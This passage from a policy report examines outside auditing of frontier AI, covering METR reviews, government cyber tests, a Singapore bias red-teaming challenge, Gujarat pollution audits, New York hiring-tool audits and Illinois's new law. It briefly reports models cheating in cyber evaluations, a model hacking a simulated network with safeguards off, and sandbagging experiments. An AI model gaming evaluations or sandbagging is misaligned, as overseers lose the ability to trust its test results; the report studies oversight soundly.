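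METR published one pointed disagreement, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

METR's pre-release tests are much smaller. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but didn't check whether the company was following its own policies. METR (2026) also tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These observations dated from 23 September, 47 days before METR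 published them.

The table compares the terms of four of METR's assessments, all of them unpaid.

| Assessment | What METR saw | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one structured interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic could check for confidential information |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning; information on their use and monitoring | One-month assessment window | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not veto the final report |
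| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Mainly the model, through a programming interface | Ten business days of access | Anthropic could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | About 15 interviews; data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |

Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors' results most often reach the public through system cards and related publications. Apollo Research's section in the GPT-6 Astra card is an example. These sections are easy to find, but the developer controls the rest of the document.

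### Invited critics and a rival company

In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the reviewers submitted criticisms and recommendations that drew on earlier drafts of the risk assessment, which focused on fine-tuning the model to increase certain dangerous capabilities. Early criticism is especially valuable for an open-weight model because a company can't recall the weights after people have downloaded them.

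Reviewing a plan early would also help with bias tests. A survey researcher who read the plan for the April audit of chatbots' advice could have caught the mismatched question numbers before anyone collected 840 replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed the safety of each other's systems in 2025. Brundage and colleagues say that third-party assessors generally have only a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools. A rival developer has more of these resources, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. It may gain if the other company looks unsafe, yet when two companies test each other, both have a reason to be lenient. These opposing motives may not cancel out. A rival's tests can supply useful technical evidence, but someone without a competing product should judge what the evidence means.

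### Government testers

Government institutes are publicly funded and don't depend on developers for income. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' pre-release testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that early access can be useful, but without details of each problem, readers can't tell how serious it was or whether the developer would have found it anyway.

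The institutes also jointly assess models from other countries. In 2026, they tested the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December, describes the institute's latest major test, which examined whether models could break into a simulated corporate network on their own. The network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

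Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 74% to 100%. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a different, 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

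The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why only the newer models succeeded. The test shows what an attacker might do with an equally capable model that lacked safeguards, but not whether a customer could use the protected public version to break into a defended company. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

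In July 2026, the institute said it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read what a model did before they trust its success rate.

### The Singapore challenge on cultural bias

The nearest equivalent for cultural bias is a red-teaming challenge that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises such exercises. IMDA says it invited many people because no single organisation could test models across all the region's languages and cultures.

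According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam tested four large language models. The University of Tokyo (2024) says that six people from universities, research bodies and the AI safety institute in Japan attended the event in Singapore. Six specialists can recognise many insults that a foreign developer would miss, but they can't represent everyone in Japan.

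The testers looked for bias related to culture, language, socio-economic status, gender, age and race. According to a newspaper article carried by Magzter, the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. Because the problem also appeared in English, better translation alone wouldn't solve it.

A count of offensive answers wouldn't show whether the models were worse in the regional languages, because testers might have made more attempts in some languages than in others. If they got 300 offensive answers from 1,000 attempts in English and 600 from 3,000 attempts in the regional languages, the failure rates would be 30% and 20%, so English would look worse. The prompts might also differ, since people often know better how to provoke an insult in their own language. For a fairer comparison, bilingual testers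 could try each idea in both languages, and the same bilingual judges could score all the replies.

The organisers of such an exercise must also decide what counts as a violation. One Malaysian tester might find a joke about an ethnic group offensive and another might find it harmless. If a single objection is enough, the organisers will record more failures, including some that most people from that culture would dismiss. If several judges have to agree, the cases will be stronger, but the judges may miss an insult that only a minority recognises. They therefore need to include people from the groups that the answers describe.

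The Singapore challenge was a structured search for failures, not an audit, because the testers tried to provoke biased answers rather than check a developer's claim against its internal records. An auditor could still turn each offensive answer into a set of paired prompts, test how often the bias appears in ordinary requests, and ask the developer whether it already knew about the bias.

IMDA repeated the challenge in January 2026 but changed its subject to data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) says that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that what works in English does not always work in regional languages. This is another reason to test security in several languages, but it doesn't show whether models have become less biased since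 2024. To find out, IMDA would have to repeat the original tests on newer models, with some new prompts.

### What changed during 2026

Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most third-party evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and those who saw a model early rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Evaluators usually worked under private contracts, tested a model once, and paid little attention to the company's management or safety culture. Together, the specialised organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

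The evaluators also faced practical problems. Some could send very few queries, and others ran into faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Overloaded services sometimes switched to a weaker model without notice. Companies often refused to guarantee that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions.

The best access given to outside assessors improved considerably in 2026. METR conducted about fifteen structured interviews at Anthropic, up from one, and saw the raw reasoning of internal models at four companies. The UK institute began testing the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. Both examined more than the public product, which few assessors had done before. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, which would allow a comparison over time.

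A few assessors have gained better access, but the field as a whole still faces limits. METR had only ten business days to test Opus 5.5. When METR's staff had their most extensive access to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the key evidence. Disputes over redactions are also likely under Dario Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators. He says Anthropic couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but it could still remove proprietary information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

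Cultural bias remained a minor topic in these assessments. The UK institute has studied flattery, political information, and whether chatbots admit to being AI in five languages, but no title on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026 refers to bias or culture. Titles are only a rough guide to its work, but METR's 2026 assessments also concentrated on loss of control and the automation of research. An evaluator who conducts 15 interviews at a developer could easily use one to ask who rates the model's answers and where they live.

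### The cases nobody sees

Published cases can't show how often outside assessment works, because developers influence which assessments take place and which results appear. If assessors start ten projects, two produce alarming results, and the companies withdraw from those two, the public sees only the eight reassuring reports. METR's four-company project allowed companies to withdraw silently, though there is no evidence that any did. A developer can also refuse access, as reportedly happened to the UK institute with Mythos 5.1.

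METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, and it may well have been right. But a company that expects a good review is more likely to invite one, so these reports provide little evidence about developers that never asked for one. They also can't show what would have happened without METR. METR's question clearly prompted Anthropic to correct its statement about training pressure, but Anthropic might eventually have corrected it anyway.

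Assessors could give a bad rating whenever a company withholds evidence, but Buck describes how this can undermine trust in the ratings. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor security rating partly because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. If assessors instead make their best guess, companies with something to hide benefit from staying silent. An assessor could publish a best estimate and a separate grade for openness, so that a company with good security but little disclosure would get credit only for its security.

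A public register would help with the missing cases. Before starting, assessors could record the developer, the question and the planned publication date, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. If a project ended early or its report never appeared, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

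## Who pays and who checks the auditor: evidence from compulsory audits

Readers could use a register to spot a missing assessment, but not to judge whether the published ones were accurate. Accuracy depends partly on the auditor's incentives. METR takes no payment, but a few non-profits funded by donations are unlikely to audit every developer every year. If auditing becomes an industry, the audited companies will probably pay for it, as they do in most other fields. Nobody has run an experiment on how this would affect audits of frontier AI, but economists have run one on pollution audits in India, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

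### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution. The state's High Court introduced the rule in 1996 because government inspections were failing. The auditor visits three times a year and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

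Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

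With the pollution board's help, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

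Late in the second year, the researchers also sent re-checkers to a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The table shows how many readings of soot and dust fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported 7% of plants as over the limit for soot and dust, while the re-checkers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution in the reformed one, so they evidently knew how to measure it and did so more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer.

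Average pollution at the plants in the reformed system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, such as losing their electricity, which the pollution board rarely imposed on plants only slightly over the limit. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

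The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade over time if re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### What carries over to a handful of developers

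Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few organisations that could examine one in depth, so random assignment would be less effective. Suppose there are four qualified auditors, but one has done consulting work for the developer and another has just hired the developer's former head of safety. The draw is then between the remaining two, and the developer can cultivate both. Auditors also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where they need this kind of preparation. For frontier AI, someone other than the developer could appoint an auditor for a non-renewable term of, say, three years.

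One advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal than one of 42 obscure firms. Duflo and colleagues accept this but doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator, given the recent record of concentrated markets in the United States.

Re-checks should transfer well for anything an auditor measures. If each finding has a 20% chance of a re-check, and a re-check always exposes a false finding, the chance of catching an auditor who files *k* false findings is

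P(caught) = 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>

That is 67% for five false findings and 89% for ten. A second team could rerun a fifth of an auditor's paired-prompt tests on a stored copy of the model, which, unlike a chimney's emissions, doesn't change between visits. Judgements, such as METR's on Anthropic's research, are harder to re-check because two careful and honest experts can disagree. Paying auditors to agree with the re-checker on these would reward them for guessing what the re-checker thinks, so accuracy bonuses are better limited to test results and counts.

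Readings just below the limit are also a warning sign. In the earlier example of a cultural fairness audit, the developer passes if no two groups differ by more than five points. If an auditor keeps reporting gaps of 4.7 or 4.9 points, someone should repeat the tests. The auditor may be reporting accurately, since the developer could have adjusted the model until it just passed. Duflo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and resolved it with re-checks, which showed that the true readings did not bunch below the limit.

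### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to the subject of cultural bias. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or staff to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), tells the auditor to calculate the share of each group that the tool selects and then compare the groups:

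impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

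The ratio doesn't account for sample size or for where the employer sets the cutoff. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference is almost 14 points, so chance alone could produce the result. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, the ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

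Auditors may also combine data from several employers. If one employer's tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's does the reverse, the ratio of men's and women's combined selection rates is 1, which hides the disparity at each employer. Combining results also hid the disparity at pymetrics.

The law's categories are poorly suited to detecting cultural bias. The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, but not religions, castes, languages or countries of birth. Under the federal categories in force when the rule took effect, a Norwegian and an Egyptian both counted as white, so an audit could give a perfect score to a tool that always preferred Norwegian applicants to Egyptian ones.

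### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported how employers had responded. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Their searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

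These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight is exempt, but would be covered if the score counted slightly more. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

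Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A poor ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for those fines at $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers on a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

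Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 published reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, compared with 2.3% of individual ratios in the earlier sample. These figures are more consistent than they seem, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations). If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 41% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one that low.

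Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate. If *s* is the number selected from the group, *a* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the true rate lies in this range:

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

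Adding 20 applicants of unknown sex to the example of 40 women selected from 100 makes the women's selection rate uncertain. It would be 33% (40 ÷ 120) if all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, and 50% (60 ÷ 120) if all 20 were women whom it selected. With the men's rate at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

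Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule allows invented test data when an employer has too few records. Gerchick and colleagues found applicant scores that came from a random number generator, and an audit of random scores will make almost any tool look fair.

### Auditors without the data, and a city that didn't check

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts about how the system worked in practice. The employer hires the auditor, but the tool's vendor often holds the data and has no duties under the law. Several auditors struggled to get the data, sometimes because of confidentiality agreements. One said the city's guidance on sampling was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even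 split because the US population is about half female.

The auditors also disagreed about who counted as independent. Some employers did their own audits, arguing that another department was independent enough. This seems to contradict the city's rule, which excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer during the audit, but the rule has little effect if nobody enforces it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who reviews public spending, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticised the handling of complaints and found compliance reviews inaccurate. The Comptroller's review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises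 Improvements*. DCI sells the audits the law requires, and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the Comptroller's figures. City officials had looked at 32 companies' published audits and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When investigators made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants were content, because an applicant rarely knows that a tool rejected her and can't see how it scored everyone else. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

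A law on frontier AI could repeat New York's mistake of putting the duty to audit on the wrong company. If a bank had to audit the chatbot it uses but the developer had no duty to help, the bank's auditor, like New York's auditors, would have a legal task and no access to the data. The contrast with Gujarat also suggests that publication is a weak substitute for penalties. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up when the regulator could learn the truth about their pollution and cut off their electricity, while New York relied on job applicants to put pressure on employers using reports that most applicants would never find.

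### Paying AI auditors

Better-known failures support the same conclusion. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2000 it earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out not to exist, and reportedly went years without getting direct confirmation from the bank that supposedly held the money. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI auditor should therefore avoid selling advice to the companies it audits, get important evidence directly from its source, and not delegate its checks to the developer's employees.

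Even after Enron, the US Congress left companies to hire and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that worked differently. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives for AI. In the meantime, they call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

The closest copy of the Gujarat system would be a pool into which each developer paid a fee based on its size. A separate body would choose the auditor and set the price, so the developers would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish its own auditor. The price matters too, because an underpaid auditor will do less thorough work even if she is independent. Insurers or large customers could pay instead. They would want to know about failures that cost them money, but possibly not about poor inheritance advice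 in Hausa. Foundations might pay to check for that, but their priorities could change.

AVERI, Brundage's institute, accepts API credits (free use of a model through its programming interface) from frontier developers but no cash. Refusing cash removes the most obvious pressure, but credits are still worth money to anyone who would otherwise buy them, and a developer can withdraw them. AVERI also accepts donations from developers' employees. Developers can't cut these off, but a donor who owns shares in a developer may lose money if an audit goes badly. These conflicts are less serious for a think tank than they would be for an organisation that signs audit reports. Requiring every developer to offer the same free access to all qualified auditors could reduce the problem further, because no company could then withdraw credits as a punishment.

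The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as a fee can. An auditor who hopes to join Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who recently left may be judging her own work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. New York's rule has hardly any. It permanently excludes people who helped to develop or distribute the tool, but anyone else could leave the vendor and start auditing its product immediately. A long ban on all movement would be damaging in frontier AI, where so few people work on outside assessment. A narrower rule could bar people from auditing a former employer for two years while letting them audit its rivals, though old loyalties or grudges may bias those audits too.

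### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, which would help customers identify competent auditors. But accreditation can't show that a competent auditor actually did the work. Every auditor in the Gujarat study already had accreditation, limits on workload and a three-year cap on serving the same plant, and under the ordinary system they still filed false reports.

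Asking applicants to find planted faults would test them better than asking for a list of degrees. The accrediting body could give an applicant ten models, some with a mild planted bias, and ask which ones have it. Someone guessing at random would get at least eight right about one time in 18. The pass mark might have to start lower than eight, since the experts in the sandbagging game got only two models in five right. The overseer could also plant a fault during a real audit, with the developer's help, to see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for such contracts, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the agent notices.

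Brundage and colleagues suggest giving these checks to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI version would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope it could change its rules as quickly as a private organisation. They also want companies, foundations, investors and insurers to pay for separate studies of audit quality as a check on the overseer.

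New York's experience shows why that extra check matters. The city was in effect overseeing the auditors and missed most of what the Comptroller found. An AI overseer's task would be easier in one respect, because it might have only ten or so major audits a year to examine. Re-checking 20% of the audits would leave out about eight, so it would do better to re-check a fifth of the measurements in every audit.

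### Government auditors

Governments could avoid most of these arrangements by doing the audits themselves. A public auditor doesn't need the developer's fees and has no customers to lose. It can work with classified information about weapons, and could have a legal right to enter the developer's offices. These are strong advantages for testing cyberattack or biological risks, and the British institute's results suggest that a public body can do demanding technical work.

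Public money doesn't guarantee access, however. The British institute reportedly missed out on early access to Mythos 5.1 and, without legal powers, could do little about it. Governments also struggle to match companies' salaries, and they want their own countries' AI companies to succeed. The regulators in the Boeing and Wirecard cases were public bodies too. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

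Political pressure is the more serious objection in the United States. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Their account doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result. But the White House has its own relationships with developers, and an official who expects a call from it may choose her tests and wording more cautiously. A fixed term for the centre's head, a budget that the administration can't cut at will, and a publication date set before testing would make interference harder.

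The danger is greater for cultural bias than for cyberattacks. Testers can establish whether a model broke into the test network, but people disagree about what counts as bias, as the dispute over "woke AI" shows. A government auditor could adopt the ruling party's definition, so the same model could pass under one president and fail under the next. Governments abroad could likewise treat criticism of themselves as an insult to the nation's culture. It would be safer for a government to require the audit and enforce access, but leave the definition and measurement of cultural bias to several bodies that no minister can dismiss. The Comptroller's review is an encouraging example, because an elected state official could criticise a city agency without the mayor's permission.

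### Who can judge for a culture

An auditor with no financial tie to any developer may still be unable to tell whether a chatbot's answer would offend a Yoruba Muslim. Someone else has to judge, and there is no accepted rule for choosing that person. Nationality is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. A nurse who left for London five years ago may know more about village inheritance customs than a professor in Lagos, but may have missed how younger people now talk. Religious leaders and community organisations can speak with authority about some things, but they may leave out people who disagree with them.

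The choice becomes easier if the auditor separates the tasks. A Nigerian lawyer can check whether an answer describes inheritance law correctly. The people an answer describes should have the most say on whether it is insulting, because outsiders may not recognise a slur or know how much it hurts. Nobody can decide for a whole culture whether a daughter should obey her father, so on such questions the auditor should report how opinions divide rather than ask a panel for a verdict.

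An average can hide the objections of the people an audit ought to protect. Suppose 100 Indian judges read an answer about marriage, and 15 of them are Dalits. If 12 of the Dalits and four of the others find it demeaning, only 16% of the panel objects, and the answer might pass. Reporting the groups separately shows that 80% of the Dalits object, compared with about 5% of the others. Random recruitment may not produce enough minority judges to reveal such a difference. If a minority makes up 10% of a country, a random panel of 30 will contain three of its members on average, and about one panel in 24 will contain none. The auditor therefore has to recruit extra judges from groups that the answers are likely to affect.

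New York's rule takes the opposite approach by letting auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a set of 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exclusion has a sound statistical purpose, since tiny samples give erratic ratios, and the rule still requires the auditor to report the group's numbers. But a chatbot auditor who has too few answers about Native Hawaiian users can ask the model more questions, while an auditor of a hiring tool has to work with the people who applied.

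People from the affected groups should also help choose the questions and the standard, before there are answers to judge. Groves and colleagues counted 46 comments in the last round of consultation on New York's rule. Developers, hiring platforms, law firms and audit firms sent 20 of them, and civil society organisations sent 13, mostly about accountability for algorithms. Labour groups had little presence, and few comments discussed the consequences for job seekers in detail. One person in the audit business later told the researchers that serving applicants wasn't the firm's responsibility, because applicants' needs differed so much from those of the companies.

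An auditor can document representation as openly as she documents her statistics. She can publish how she found the judges, who paid them, where they live, which languages they speak, and how many belong to each relevant religion, caste or ethnic group, as long as this doesn't identify anyone who could face reprisals. She can also report how often judges from the same group agreed, and let dissenters explain their judgments in the report. She can adapt the Gujarat re-check by having a second organisation recruit its own panel to judge a random fifth of the answers. If the two panels from the same country disagree sharply, her result depends on whom she asked, and she should say so before telling the developer that its model has passed.

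## What laws, standards and voluntary agreements require

No law yet requires a frontier developer to have outsiders check whether its chatbot treats cultural groups fairly. Lawmakers' rules for frontier AI have focused on catastrophic risk. Most require developers to disclose how they handle that risk but not to hire anyone to check. Illinois was the first US state to require an outside check. Audits may not happen even when a law requires them, as New York City found with its law on hiring tools.

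### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its audit requirement starts later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the definition if that is later.

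To meet the definition, a company must have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Reaching the computing threshold would take about a month with 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and are busy 40% of the time. A developer with an unusually efficient training method could build a model close to the best available and still fall below that threshold.

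The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The developer must follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls".

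Most of this resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed, and a lax framework can also pass, because Illinois sets no maximum level of risk. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". The ban on false statements could make the audits more thorough. If a developer says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor who takes the ban seriously will want to examine the tests behind that claim.

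Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act doesn't mention querying the model, examining its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that these are necessary, but a developer could reply that they aren't "materials". The act would therefore permit an AAL-2 audit but wouldn't guarantee even the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-1.

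Employees may also hesitate to talk to auditors. The act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list outside auditors. An engineer who told an auditor that her team had left out its worst test results would need protection from another law.

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody is responsible for re-checking the auditor's work. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same client. It is unclear whether a consulting contract, like the ones Arthur Andersen had with Enron, counts as a financial interest.

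Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The audit provisions don't entitle them to an unredacted one, though lawmakers evidently expected officials to hold some, because the act exempts unredacted audit reports in their hands from freedom-of-information requests. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and may have to decide whether to do so from a copy the developer has redacted.

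The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could in theory save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though the bad publicity probably makes this unattractive. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

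### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are disclosure laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act's definitions and thresholds closely follow both laws, including New York's later amendments. But neither the California nor the New York law requires independent audits (Cooley, 2026). Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

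*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report expresses hope that this will produce better evidence for later laws, but also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the state must rely mostly on what the companies say.

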